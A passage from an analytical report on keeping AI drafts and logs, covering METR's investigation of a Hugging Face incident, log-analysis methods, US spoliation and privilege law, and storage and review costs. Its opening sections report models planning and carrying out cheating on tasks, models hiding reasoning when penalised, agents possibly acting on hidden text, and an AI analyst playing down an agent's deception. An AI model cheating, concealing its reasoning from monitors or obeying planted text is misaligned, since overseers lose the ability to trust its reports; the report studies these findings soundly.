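METR's conclusion about motive depends heavily on reasoning traces, which may not reflect what drove a model's output. Ezell and colleagues warn of this, citing 2023 research on models far older than those in the Hugging Face case. They also cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI models wrote out plans to cheat on a task before cheating. In the same study, penalising such reasoning during training could lead models to hide what they were doing.

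Traces are therefore better at confirming a plan than at ruling one out. If an agent writes that it will send a file to an outside address and then does so, the trace and the action support each other. But an agent whose trace contains no such plan may still have sent the file because of the hidden text. METR's finding is more convincing than one based on traces alone, because the agents' messages and days of work also show an interest in the scoring.

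METR found no agents planning to falsify their reasoning traces. It isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may not have expected the scorer to read the traces. METR looked for such plans in the traces, so it could have missed an agent that falsified its reasoning without first writing that it would.

In the benefits case, the trace would help little in finding where the wrong figure came from. If the model received $2,090 and wrote $2,900, the input and output already show the error. But a trace might suggest why it happened, for example if the model had added a one-off payment to the monthly income. The agency could then look for other claimants with one-off payments.

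### Logs too long to read

The benefits officer's three prompts and three drafts would take a few minutes to read, but many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens each. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct 17,600 actions by hand. Hugging Face and METR both used AI to analyse their logs. METR's analysis used about $400,000 worth of services that OpenAI provided free.

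Searching for keywords takes much less work but can miss a lot. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,247 transcripts from hacking tests. To measure how often models had refused to continue, the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that were clear to a human reader, because the models had worded them differently. The paper recommends first reading a sample of transcripts, including unusual ones such as suspiciously quick successes. An AI model can then search the rest, with people checking its results.

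METR found that checking difficult. Its AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and their mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third played down an agent's plainly deceptive act. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident it would have noticed. Using another company's model as a second reader might have reduced this risk.

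Human readers also made mistakes. The METR researchers at first mistook one agent's name for a project phase, and learned otherwise only on their third visit. Still, they judged that they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. An organisation that keeps a log can analyse it again with a better model or a different question, so a log too long to read today may still be worth keeping.

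## The duty to preserve drafts when a lawsuit is expected

An organisation investigating its own incident can usually choose how long to keep its logs. Once it has good reason to expect a lawsuit, however, US law requires it to preserve anything relevant to the case. Losing or destroying that evidence is called spoliation, and a court can penalise it. Before it has reason to expect a lawsuit, litigation law imposes no general duty to keep anything, so an agency can let its AI drafts expire after 30 days unless another law, such as a public-records act, requires it to keep them.

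### When the duty begins

The best-known statement of the duty comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, a sex-discrimination case against the bank UBS. Laura Zubulake, an employee, asked the court to penalise UBS for losing backup tapes that might have held emails from key staff. Judge Scheindlin (2003) held that UBS had a duty to preserve the tapes.

Zubulake complained to the federal agency for workplace discrimination in August 2001. But according to *Zubulake IV*, a summary of the ruling, the company's duty to preserve documents began in April, because by then almost everyone who dealt with her had realised that she might sue. If only one or two colleagues had suspected this, the company as a whole would not generally have had that duty.

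According to Scheindlin, a company facing a lawsuit must keep unique, relevant evidence that might help the other side, but need not keep "every shred of paper". It must therefore suspend routine deletion and issue a litigation hold, an internal order to stop deleting material relevant to the case.

UBS's lawyers told staff several times to keep relevant emails. But according to *Duty to Preserve E-Data When Litigation Threatens*, their instructions never mentioned backup tapes, so the IT department kept recycling the tapes until Zubulake asked for the emails on them. Judge Scheindlin refused to instruct the jury that the lost tapes would have hurt UBS, but she made the bank pay for questioning witnesses again.

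A hold that does not mention AI chats could fail in the same way. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend reports in *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* that no court has created a special standard for AI material, so the ordinary duty applies. It advises lawyers to name prompts, outputs and logs in the hold, find out how long each tool keeps them, and switch off automatic deletion or export the material. Someone also has to check that this was done. Potomac Law, another firm, warns that senior executives may use personal AI accounts with deletion settings that their company has never seen.

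### How Rule 37(e) works

In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what a court can do about lost electronic information. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the rule with the notes of the committee that drafted it. A judge has up to five questions to answer:

1. Did the party lose the material after its duty to preserve it had begun? If the material had already gone, the rule does not apply.
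2. Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is the material impossible to restore or replace? If another copy turns up, the court should take no further measures.
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the material? Only then may the court presume that it was unfavourable, instruct a jury to that effect, or decide the whole case against the party.

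Reasonable steps need not be perfect. The committee notes that records can be lost despite them, for example when a computer room floods or a cloud service fails. A judge should also consider what the party could afford and how much experience it had with lawsuits. Routine deletion in good faith counts in the party's favour, but a party that expects a lawsuit may have to interrupt it. A large agency would struggle to argue that it didn't know its chat tool deleted old conversations, since the committee expects lawyers to learn how their clients' systems work.

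If the loss caused harm but nobody intended the loss, a judge can still respond in many ways, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing material or excluding evidence that the material might have contradicted. The committee let judges decide who must prove the harm. It could be unfair to require proof from a person who never saw the lost drafts and may not know what they contained.

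The requirement of intent dates from December 2015. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, reports that several federal appeals courts had previously held that negligence could justify a presumption against the party that lost the evidence, while others disagreed. The committee decided that even gross negligence was not enough. Someone who destroys evidence on purpose probably thought it was damaging, but a careless person may have lost evidence that would have helped them. This reasoning suits AI drafts well, because an agency that accidentally loses a batch may have lost proof that its officers were correcting the tool's errors.

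### The benefits case at three dates

Rule 37(e) would matter only if the claimant's dispute went beyond the agency's internal appeal and reached a federal court. Even then, courts often review benefits refusals on the agency's own file, with little or no discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material). But the drafts would be important evidence if the claimant could bring a case with full discovery, arguing that the agency let an AI tool decide claims without real human review.

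In month two, before anyone has complained, the agency's software deletes the three drafts under its ordinary 30-day setting. The officer believes the letter is correct. The deletion is almost certainly not spoliation, even if the third draft was a federal record that the agency should have kept. The committee's notes treat the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit as separate from duties under other laws, so an agency can breach another law without breaching that duty.

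The committee tells courts to consider how far a party was on notice that litigation was likely and that the particular information would be relevant. The claimant could argue that an agency refusing thousands of claims must know that some people will sue, but that general expectation is much weaker than notice that this claimant will. The case would be different if the claimant had phoned to threaten a lawsuit, or if the officer had noticed the wrong income and deleted the drafts to hide the error.

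Suppose instead that the officer used the Gemini app under its default settings. It is now month fourteen, the appeal letter has arrived, and the drafts will be deleted in four months. Whether the agency must stop the deletion depends partly on the letter. If it simply asks someone to check the income, the agency may reasonably expect that correcting the figure will settle the matter. If it comes from a lawyer who threatens to sue, the duty to preserve the drafts has almost certainly begun. An agency that then let them expire in month eighteen would have failed to take an easy step to save them, although the same deletion would have been lawful before the letter arrived.

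**Month fifteen, after a hold.** The agency's lawyers order staff to keep everything about the claim, but nobody tells the administrator of the Gemini app, and the drafts expire. If the officer had saved a copy in the case system, the court would not need to do anything more. If not, the judge would have to decide how much the loss hurt the claimant. The claimant could argue that the income was wrong with hardly any difficulty, since the letter and the file already prove it, but could find it much harder to make an argument about how the officer reviewed the drafts. The judge might bar the officer from testifying that the drafts had given the correct income. But without evidence of intent, the judge could not presume that the drafts would have proved the claimant's case.

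If the officer instead read the hold, opened the chat and deleted it, the court could well infer intent and make that presumption. But it might also have to decide whether the officer's intent counts as the agency's.

### The *New York Times*'s missing logs

The *New York Times* made a mistake much like the administrator's. Its employees use OpenAI's models through an internal tool called ChatExplorer, which the newspaper made generally available to staff in December 2023, two weeks before it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Its in-house lawyers ordered a hold on the tool's logs, which contain employees' prompts and the models' outputs. The employee responsible for the hold thought the logs were already under a one-year retention policy, but the system deleted them after 90 days. OpenAI says about five months of logs were lost, from November 2023 to March 2024.

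OpenAI and Microsoft asked for all the surviving logs, and OpenAI also asked to question a representative of the newspaper for four hours about the missing ones. Judge Wang refused both requests (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The case was about what the companies had done with the newspaper's articles, so how the newspaper's employees used the companies' models was not relevant. Because the logs were irrelevant, their accidental loss did not raise an issue under Rule 37(e).

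The ruling therefore gives little reassurance to organisations that lose relevant AI logs. Wang did not decide whether the newspaper had taken reasonable steps to preserve them. The newspaper was about to sue, so it could hardly have denied expecting a lawsuit, and the employee had apparently assumed the retention period without checking it. If the logs had been relevant, the court might have ordered measures to repair any harm. The most severe penalties would probably have been unavailable, because a mistake about a setting is not an intent to hide evidence. The newspaper later moved the logs to storage with a 360-day retention period and made a second copy to keep for ten years.

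A court can also order a party to preserve records. In the same litigation, the court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output that the company would otherwise have deleted, and ended the ongoing duty that October, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

### A lawyer who deleted his ChatGPT account

Intent was much easier to establish in *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. H. Gregory Harp, a solo lawyer, had filed a brief with four quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. At a hearing on April 20, 2026, he told the judge that he had used ChatGPT for a general search but it had not written "a single word" of the brief. He offered to look for his chat history, and the judge ordered him that day to hand over every conversation about the case.

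Three days later, Harp deleted his account. He would have kept access until April 30, one day after the court's deadline, but he requested a $5.27 refund for the unused days, which ended his access immediately. He then told the court that his account "has been deleted" and that he had tried in good faith to recover it. The court worked out what had happened from OpenAI's automatic emails, which it had also ordered him to produce. They showed that he had bought a paid subscription four days before filing the brief, although he had told the judge he used the free version.

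The court inferred that the missing history would have shown that ChatGPT generated the four quotations. It doubted that Rule 37(e) applied, because the rule concerns depriving "another party" of information and Harp had deprived the court. It relied instead on its inherent power to punish bad faith, and said that the rule would have allowed the same inference.

The judge publicly reprimanded Harp, suspended him from practising in that court for six months, removed him from the case and sent the order to the state bar. On June 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ordered him to explain why it should not suspend him too (*In re H. Gregory Harp*, 2026). Two months before suspending Harp, the same judge had declined to suspend, fine or disqualify a lawyer in another case who admitted to careless use of AI and apologised.

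*Miller* is an easy case, because the court had asked for specific chats and Harp deleted them within days. It does not help much with the harder question of when an organisation must save chats that nobody has yet requested.

### The deleted chats in the Krafton dispute

This question came up in a dispute over a video-game studio. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. By May 2025, Krafton expected to owe most of the extra money. On June 2, a colleague warned Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, that firing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could bring a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT for help. ChatGPT later produced a strategy for pressuring the studio, and Krafton followed most of it before dismissing the leaders in July.

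In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, the Delaware judge, Will (2026), ruled that Krafton had breached the contract and that its stated reasons for the dismissals were pretexts. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the first of these chats. Will could still quote some of ChatGPT's advice because Kim had passed it on to colleagues in workplace messages. The missing prompts might have shown whether Kim had asked for a plan to take over the studio or ChatGPT had suggested one without being asked.

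The studio's former owners tried to obtain Kim's original queries. According to Potomac Law, Krafton answered that they "no longer exist" and that Kim had written them before anyone reasonably expected a lawsuit. But a party that begins to expect a lawsuit must keep any chat that still exists, however innocently it was written. Whether Krafton met this duty therefore depends on when the chats were deleted, and Will's footnote recording Kim's admission does not give that date. The June 2 warning suggests that Krafton saw the danger early, though the company could reply that a warning about what might follow a dismissal is not the same as expecting a lawsuit.

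On the day of the dismissals, one of the studio's founders suggested that his colleagues check their company ChatGPT accounts for anything "incriminating". Krafton in turn accused them of destroying relevant data afterward.

No published ruling decided whether Kim's queries would have been discoverable if he had kept them. Potomac Law expected the second phase of the case, on damages, to show how the court would treat the deletions. But the parties had settled by July 1, 2026 (Zwiezen, 2026, *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled*).

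Kim's deletions might have been riskier in Delaware than in a federal court, because Delaware's courts can presume facts against a party that was only reckless. In May 2026, another Delaware judge ruled in a case about executives of a wrestling company who had discussed business on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. They had received two legal holds, yet repeatedly changed the deletion settings, often around important moments in a merger. Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and colleagues report in *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages* that the judge found the executives at least reckless. He presumed a limited set of facts in the investors' favour and required clear and convincing evidence to rebut them. Under Rule 37(e), recklessness would not have been enough for a federal court to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable.

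The same judge held that the duty to preserve can begin before anyone issues a litigation hold, because lawsuits over mergers are so common that sophisticated parties expect them. The claimant in the benefits case might make a similar argument, but it would be weaker unless a large share of the agency's refusals ended in court.

### Reasons to delete early and reasons to keep

These rules give an organisation a strong reason to delete AI drafts early and on a fixed schedule. If its software erases every chat after 30 days, it will seldom have any left when a complaint arrives. It will not have to explain embarrassing prompts or pay lawyers to check old chats for privileged material, and Rule 37(e) will not apply to chats already deleted. Potomac Law suggests temporary chats as a possible way to reduce legal risk, as long as no hold or other duty to preserve applies.

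The deletion schedule has to be genuine. The committee that wrote an earlier version of the rule warned that a party may not let routine deletion continue in order to destroy particular information it has to preserve. An agency that had always deleted chats after 30 days would be in a much better position than one that shortened the period from a year to 30 days the week an appeal arrived.

Gross argues in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that fear of sanctions makes potential litigants keep far more electronic information than they need, at considerable cost. The drafters of the 2015 rule shared this concern, which is partly why they restricted the most severe penalties to intentional loss. This also weakened one of the reasons to keep drafts, because losing them by accident became less risky.

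A better reason to keep drafts is that they can prove good faith. If Harp was telling the truth about his brief, his chat history would have been the best evidence, but he destroyed it. An agency accused of letting a tool decide its cases could produce drafts in which its officers corrected the tool's mistakes. Without those drafts, it would have to rely on the officers' memories of letters they signed more than a year earlier.

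Many organisations probably have more reason to delete drafts than to keep them. Deleting saves money and avoids risk immediately, whereas a draft helps the organisation only if someone sues and the draft is both relevant and favourable. An organisation that suspects its staff are signing AI drafts unread has even more reason to choose a short retention period, so the drafts an outside auditor would most want to see may be among the least likely to be kept.

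### Why a litigation hold cannot replace a retention schedule

A hold can preserve only what still exists when someone expects a lawsuit. In the benefits case, the drafts might be gone by then, and the hold would preserve only the letter and the file, which the agency would have had anyway.

The duty also covers only material relevant to a particular dispute. The *New York Times* faced no penalty for losing five months of logs because they had no bearing on its copyright claim. Those logs might still have helped an editor check whether reporters had put a chatbot's invented facts into articles. A hold for one benefits claimant would not normally protect drafts of the same kind of wrong letter sent to other claimants who never complained. When the lawsuit ends, the agency can lift the hold and resume deletion, even if an auditor might want the drafts a year later.

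The agency would do better to set an ordinary retention period than to treat every decision as a possible lawsuit, which would require it to keep every draft indefinitely. The law requires preservation only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. The agency should base the retention period on how long people have to appeal and how often auditors examine its decisions, and use legal holds to extend it for particular cases.

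## The cost of storing, searching and disclosing drafts in court cases

Organisations that object to the burden of keeping AI drafts may mean any of three costs. The first is storage, which they pay for every year whether or not anyone sues, though it costs next to nothing for text. The second arises if someone does sue. Lawyers or software then have to find the relevant drafts and review them before the organisation hands them over, and the review can cost tens of thousands of dollars for one lawsuit. The third is the cost of losing a case because a draft helped the other side. Nobody publishes figures for this, but it may be what worries many organisations most.

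### What storage costs

Suppose the benefits agency has 10,000 staff, and each has 20 exchanges (a prompt and its output) with an AI tool per day, 250 working days a year. That makes 50 million exchanges a year. At 10 kilobytes each, enough for about 1,600 words of plain text, they would take up about 500 gigabytes, which would fit on a good laptop.

Standard storage in a single region costs about $0.02 per gigabyte per month at the rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, so keeping the year's exchanges would cost about $120 a year. The archive class, which suits data that customers seldom read, would cost about $7 a year. If the agency kept everything for seven years, it would then hold 3.5 terabytes and pay about $840 a year at the standard rate.

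The number of files can affect the cost more than their size does. Google Cloud charges $0.005 for every 1,000 files saved in standard storage, so saving each exchange separately would cost $250, twice as much as storing them all for a year. In the archive class, saving them would cost $2,500. Some of Amazon's cheaper classes bill any file under 128 kilobytes as if it were that size, which is nearly 13 times the size of one exchange, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*. The agency could avoid most of these charges by bundling each day's exchanges into one file, but staff would then find it harder to pull out or delete one claimant's drafts.

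Storage may not keep getting cheaper. Sayer (2026), in *Grand prix*, reported that the French company OVHcloud was raising some of its cloud prices by up to 87 percent because components had become more expensive. Even if the agency's storage bill doubled, it would be only $240. Backups, security and staff to run the system would cost far more, but the agency already pays for most of these to look after its case files.

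Storing AI drafts would cost a police department little, although a California police association objected to the cost of retaining them. A department that wrote 100,000 reports a year from 5-kilobyte drafts, about the longest that Draft One produces, would pay about 12 cents a year for storage. Changing the software and training officers would cost more, but most of that would be a one-time expense.

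Agent logs and recordings take up much more space. The table assumes that every working day each of the 10,000 staff produces either a million-token agent log (4 megabytes), an hour of compressed speech (30 megabytes) or an hour of video (2 gigabytes). These sizes are rough, and real files vary widely.

| One year's material | Volume | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
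| Text exchanges | 500 gigabytes | $120 | $7 |
| Agent logs | 10 terabytes | $2,400 | $144 |
| Audio | 75 terabytes | $18,000 | $1,080 |
| Video | 5,000 terabytes | $1.2 million | $72,000 |

Storing video would strain the budget of an agency with 10,000 staff, but storing AI drafts would not. A draft that an AI tool writes from a recording is only a page or two of text. Police departments that keep body-camera footage do so mainly for other reasons, so including the footage in the cost of keeping AI drafts greatly overstates that cost.

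### What finding and reviewing drafts costs

To answer a request for documents in a lawsuit, an organisation collects material that might be relevant, processes it (which includes removing duplicates and converting files) and reviews it. Reviewers decide which documents the other side asked for and which the organisation may withhold, for example because they contain legal advice.

RAND, a US research institute, measured these costs in its 2012 study *Where the Money Goes*, using figures for 57 cases from eight very large companies. In a typical case, review took 73 percent of the spending, processing 19 percent and collection 8 percent. The companies chose the cases, so the sample was not representative, and the figures are now old. No comparable breakdown exists for cases about AI drafts, but review is probably still the largest expense.

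The best recent figures are prices from ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), in which 53 lawyers, vendors and other practitioners, nearly all in the United States, reported what they believed the market charged. For human review, the most common answer was $0.50 to $1.00 per document, although about a third did not know. For review with generative AI, answers clustered between $0.11 and $0.50.

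Suppose one lawsuit required the agency to review 50,000 exchanges, or 0.1 percent of its total for a year. If each exchange counted as one document, human review would cost $25,000 to $50,000, and AI-assisted review would cost $5,500 to $25,000. Even at the lowest price for human review, reviewing one exchange costs as much as storing about 200,000 for a year.

The 0.1 percent figure is only an assumption. Reviewing only the claimant's own three prompts and three drafts would cost a few dollars. A case about the agency's whole approach to AI might require human review of 1 percent of the exchanges, which would cost $250,000 to $500,000.

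These sums also depend on the agency being able to find the right 50,000 exchanges. Those exchanges total only half a gigabyte, which a vendor would process for less than $40 at the rates most respondents gave. But if the agency couldn't pick them out and sent the vendor all 500 gigabytes, processing at $25 to $75 per gigabyte would cost $12,500 to $37,500. Keeping the whole collection on a searchable legal platform at $10 per gigabyte per month would cost another $5,000 a month, about 500 times what Google charges for plain storage. An agency could avoid most of these extra costs by saving each exchange under the number of the claim it concerned.

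### How much AI has lowered the cost of review

AI-assisted review is probably cheaper than human review, but the survey does not establish by how much. The saving could be anywhere from zero to 89 percent, depending on which ends of the price ranges are compared. RAND suggested in 2012 that complaints about the cost of discovery would fade only if review became about 75 percent cheaper. If human review costs $1.00 per document, that would mean a price of about $0.25, and slightly more than half of the respondents who gave a price for AI review put it at $0.25 or less.

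However, quoted prices can leave out large costs. Nearly 40 percent of respondents to the ComplexDiscovery survey did not know how their contracts dealt with documents that the AI failed to process, and 19 percent said these documents went to human reviewers at the standard rate. If a tenth of the agency's 50,000 exchanges went to human reviewers for this reason, it would add $2,500 to $5,000 to the bill.

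RAND cited an older study in which predictive coding (software that learns from lawyers' decisions on a sample of documents) would have saved about 80 percent of the lawyers' hours. That figure left out the vendor's fees, and none of the eight companies RAND studied was using the technology.

Human review has never been a very reliable standard for judging AI. In another study that RAND described, seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions reviewed 28,000 documents, grouped by topic. One team judged 23 percent of the groups relevant to the request, while another judged 54 percent relevant. An agency that paid for human review could still miss important drafts or hand over many irrelevant ones.

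Prices per document are of little use for agent logs, which can run to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. According to RAND, speed readers can skim about 1,000 words a minute while understanding roughly half of them, so a single log of that length would take one reader more than 12 hours. At $40 an hour, near the middle of the survey's rates for reviewers, that is $500. If a lawsuit called for 0.1 percent of the agency's agent logs, or 2,500 of them, human review at $500 each would cost $1.25 million.

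METR's AI analysis of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of services. The analysis went much deeper than a lawyer's check for relevance would, but it suggests that reviewing agent logs can be expensive even with AI.

### The proportionality test

US courts can limit these costs. Under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can demand material only if it is relevant, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case". The judge considers:

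- how important the issues in the case are
- how much money is in dispute
- how easily each side can get the information
- what resources each side has
- how much the material would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

No single factor decides whether disclosure is proportionate. In the benefits case, the agency could hardly call it disproportionate to hand over six short texts about the claimant's own refusal. It would have a much stronger objection if the claimant asked for all 50,000 exchanges in a dispute over a benefit worth $6,000 a year. The claimant could reply that only the agency has the drafts, and that the case concerns whether officials or software decide people's incomes.

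A judge might settle this by ordering a sample. If the agency produced the prompts and drafts for 300 refusals, with six texts for each refusal, human reviewers would read 1,800 documents at a cost of $900 to $1,800. That would be enough to show whether the officers ever corrected the tool's mistakes, and the judge could order more if the sample showed problems.

The test weakens the argument that an organisation should delete its drafts to avoid having to review too many in a future lawsuit. A judge who knows what the dispute is about can compare the cost of a request with its value. Deleting everything in advance makes that comparison impossible and destroys the six useful documents that would have been cheap to produce, along with the thousands that no court would have ordered the organisation to produce.

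### When prompts are protected from disclosure

Two legal protections can allow a party to withhold relevant prompts from the other side. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit and protects a lawyer's opinions most strongly.

Neither protection would normally cover the benefits officer's prompts and drafts, because the officer was deciding a claim, not consulting a lawyer or preparing for a lawsuit. (A government agency could separately claim a privilege for its internal deliberations.) The two protections matter more when people use AI to prepare for a dispute that has already begun.

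**Lawyers' prompts.** In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), lawyers for copyright owners questioned ChatGPT to test their case against OpenAI. A federal court in California held that the prompts were opinion work product because they contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". The other side can almost never obtain such material. Like handwritten questions for a witness, a lawyer's prompts can reveal what the lawyer thinks the weak points are.

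In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges when they searched his home.

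Rakoff found that attorney-client privilege did not apply, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also could not expect confidentiality, because the privacy policy he had accepted allowed Anthropic to train on his chats and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and giving them the documents afterwards could not make the documents privileged. If Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him in confidence, he had given up the privilege over that too.

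The work-product argument failed too, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. But Rakoff said that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional assisting them, and the privilege might have applied.

Other courts have given AI chats more protection. On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a federal court in Michigan refused in *Warner v. Gilbarco* to make a plaintiff who had no lawyer hand over her AI chats. It reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", so using one reveals nothing to an opponent. Potomac Law reports that in June, a Texas business court rejected Rakoff's reasoning in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* and protected certain ChatGPT conversations as work product.

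Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend the result in *Heppner* and treat people who represent themselves separately from those who have lawyers. That distinction explains *Warner*, since a person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's thinking, but it does not settle whether typing something into a chatbot discloses it. The Michigan and Texas courts seem to have the better argument on disclosure for work product, because a person normally loses that protection only by exposing the material to an opponent. The federal civil rule on work product also expressly covers documents a party prepares for itself, so Rakoff's insistence on a lawyer's involvement may carry less weight outside criminal cases.

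A party can lose work-product protection by using the protected material as evidence. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), music publishers suing Anthropic indicated that their investigators would testify about an investigation that used AI. The court held that the publishers had given up protection for the prompts and outputs from after the lawsuit began. It did not order them to produce the earlier ones, because Anthropic could question the witnesses effectively using the investigation's statistics. In *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters* (2025), a lawyer disclosed part of a ChatGPT transcript, and a New York court ordered the whole transcript disclosed.

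Expert witnesses run a similar risk. According to Blakes' *Prompts and Production* (2026), a note from a Canadian law firm, a federal court in Connecticut ordered an environmental group suing Shell to disclose every prompt its expert had used. The expert said she had used AI only to narrow down which documents to read, but the court considered choosing what to read part of her method. The order was being challenged in June 2026.

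An organisation can't make its ordinary AI records secret just by involving a lawyer. In October 2025, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court refused to treat a spreadsheet of employees' prompts and outputs as privileged, although in-house lawyers had supposedly asked for it. The spreadsheet contained no entries by lawyers and no legal advice. *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* concludes that companies should expect to disclose their business or compliance tests of AI. If the benefits agency measured how many errors its officers caught, a claimant's lawyer might obtain the results. Unfortunately, this gives the agency a reason not to collect them.

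These protections also add to the cost of review, because someone has to check for legal advice before the agency hands anything over. Keeping the legal department's chats separate from the benefits officers' would make that check much cheaper.

### Is the burden a good reason to delete?

Cost is a weak reason to delete text drafts. Storing them costs too little to matter, and the cost of reviewing them arises only in a lawsuit, where a judge can limit it. Cost is a stronger reason to delete agent logs, which are cheap to store but may be very expensive to analyse. It is strongest for organisations that face frequent lawsuits and cannot search their own records.

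Some organisations also don't want others to use their own drafts to contradict them. Axon's product manager gave much the same reason for not saving the drafts Draft One produces. In the Krafton case, the judge used ChatGPT's advice to the chief executive as evidence against the company.

This fear is partly reasonable, because a draft can mislead. The benefits officer might ask the tool for the strongest reasons to refuse a claim, and then to grant it. A lawyer who quoted only the first prompt could make a careful officer look prejudiced. Potomac Law warns that even a neutral question, such as whether a contract requires a company to make a certain payment, is risky. If the company later goes against the chatbot's answer, it may seem to have knowingly broken the contract, even if the chatbot was wrong.

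Deleting the drafts is a poor solution to this problem because it destroys the second prompt as well as the first. The complete exchange would help the officer more, like the full transcript the court ordered in *T.B.* Judges can also exclude evidence if its tendency to mislead substantially outweighs its value. These remedies are imperfect because a settlement or a news story may come long before a judge rules.

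An agency's wish to avoid being accurately contradicted by its own records deserves much less sympathy than its wish to avoid the cost of reviewing irrelevant documents. Suppose an officer testifies that they checked the claimant's income, but the chat contains the instruction "just finish it, I haven't got time to check". The agency may lose the case because of that line, but the claimant benefits and the result is more accurate. Money spent on reviewing irrelevant documents benefits neither side.

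Disclosing a damaging record can help the organisation. In the English case *Cork v. Smith*, a law firm relied on a statutory provision that did not exist as quoted. According to Blakes, the firm gave the court its lawyer's chat transcripts, which showed that the chatbot had invented the wording but had warned the lawyer to verify it. Although the transcripts were damning for the lawyer, the judge praised the firm's candour and referred the matter to the regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings.

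A private company with no legal duty to keep its drafts may understandably discard them to protect itself, but legislators deciding whether to require retention should give that motive no weight. A public agency can't legitimately discard drafts for this reason, because its job is to get claimants' benefits right, and a claimant who proves a mistake helps it do that.

An outsider can rarely tell whether an agency deletes drafts after 30 days to save money or for another reason, because the drafts are gone either way. An offer to pay might reveal the motive. Federal judges can make the side that requests documents pay some of the expense, so a claimant's lawyer could offer to pay for reviewing the drafts. If the agency still objected to keeping them, cost would probably not be its main concern.

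## Privacy and the personal data in drafts

Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to delete AI drafts, because the people at risk often have no say in whether an organisation keeps the drafts. In the benefits case, the claimant never used the AI tool. The officer entered the claimant's details, and the claimant cannot see or delete the chat.

### Why a draft can reveal more than the letter

An officer using AI to draft a letter about a claimant's income needs to give it only a few facts, but may paste in the claimant's whole file, including medical reports and the names of their children. The officer may also ask whether the bank statements suggest an undeclared partner, receive a page of speculation and drop the idea. The chat would then contain personal details and speculation that don't appear in the letter.

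Drafts also preserve false statements that a reviewer removed. If the tool confused two people and wrote that the claimant had a criminal conviction, the officer would delete the sentence. But if the agency kept the draft, the sentence would stay on file next to the claimant's name, and a later reader or an AI tool searching the agency's files could treat it as fact. The agency can reduce this risk by labelling the draft as unverified AI text and keeping it out of ordinary searches.

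Prompts contain information about the officer too, such as what they didn't know and how quickly they worked. In Nowak, a 2017 case brought by an Irish trainee accountant, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data and also related to the examiner. By the same reasoning, an officer's prompt about a claimant is probably personal data about both of them.

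### European rules for and against keeping drafts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains strong rules both for and against keeping drafts, though it would not normally apply to a US benefits agency. Suppose instead that the agency is in Austria.

| GDPR provision | What it requires | What it means for the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, data minimisation | Hold only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose | The agency needs a reason to keep each draft, and any medical reports in the prompts |
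| Article 5, storage limitation | Keep data that identify people no longer than the purpose requires | The agency has to set an end date or review the need regularly |
| Article 17, erasure | Delete data on request in certain cases, such as when the purpose has ended | The claimant can ask for deletion, but the agency can refuse if it needs the drafts for a legal duty, an official task or a legal claim |
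| Article 5, accountability | Be able to demonstrate compliance with the principles | The agency may need evidence of how it used the claimant's data |
| Article 15, access | Give people meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions | The agency has to know what its tool did with the data |

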